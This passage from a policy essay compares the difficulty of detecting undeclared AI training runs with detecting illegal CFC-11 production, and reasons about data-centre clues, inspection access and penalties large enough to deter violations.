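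Repeating tests at random works because the model is still there to test again. Finding an undeclared training run is much harder, because a computation releases no chemical that identifies it and the operator can delete the records afterward. By contrast, CFC-11 has no known natural source and stays in the atmosphere for about half a century, so an air sample in Hawaii can reveal illegal production on another continent. Stations in South Korea and Japan could help locate the factories without China's permission.

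Outsiders have other clues. A very large data centre needs land, cooling and as much electricity as a city, so satellite images can reveal it and power companies can notice it. Chip sellers know what they shipped, and employees may disclose what they know. But most of these clues show only that a data centre exists, not what it is being used for. The same chips can process a bank's data or train a dangerous model, and may use about as much electricity for either. A developer could also split a training run across several smaller sites. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need access to them or to trustworthy meters, and both usually require the host's cooperation.

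There is also less time to catch a violation in AI training. When scientists published the evidence on CFC-11, about six years after emissions began to rise, the damage to the ozone layer was still limited. A training run may last a few months, and the developer can then copy the model anywhere, so shutting down the data centre would not undo the training.

The less likely a violation is to be detected, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In the earlier example, a state that stood to gain $10 million from hiding a training run, and had a 50% chance of being caught, would have to face a loss of $20 million to be deterred. If the chance were 20%, the loss would have to be $50 million, or 25 years of its grant for inspectors. No fund could credibly threaten a loss that large by withholding its own payments, so in host states it would make more sense to spend heavily on meters and independent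 inspectors than to rely on larger penalties.
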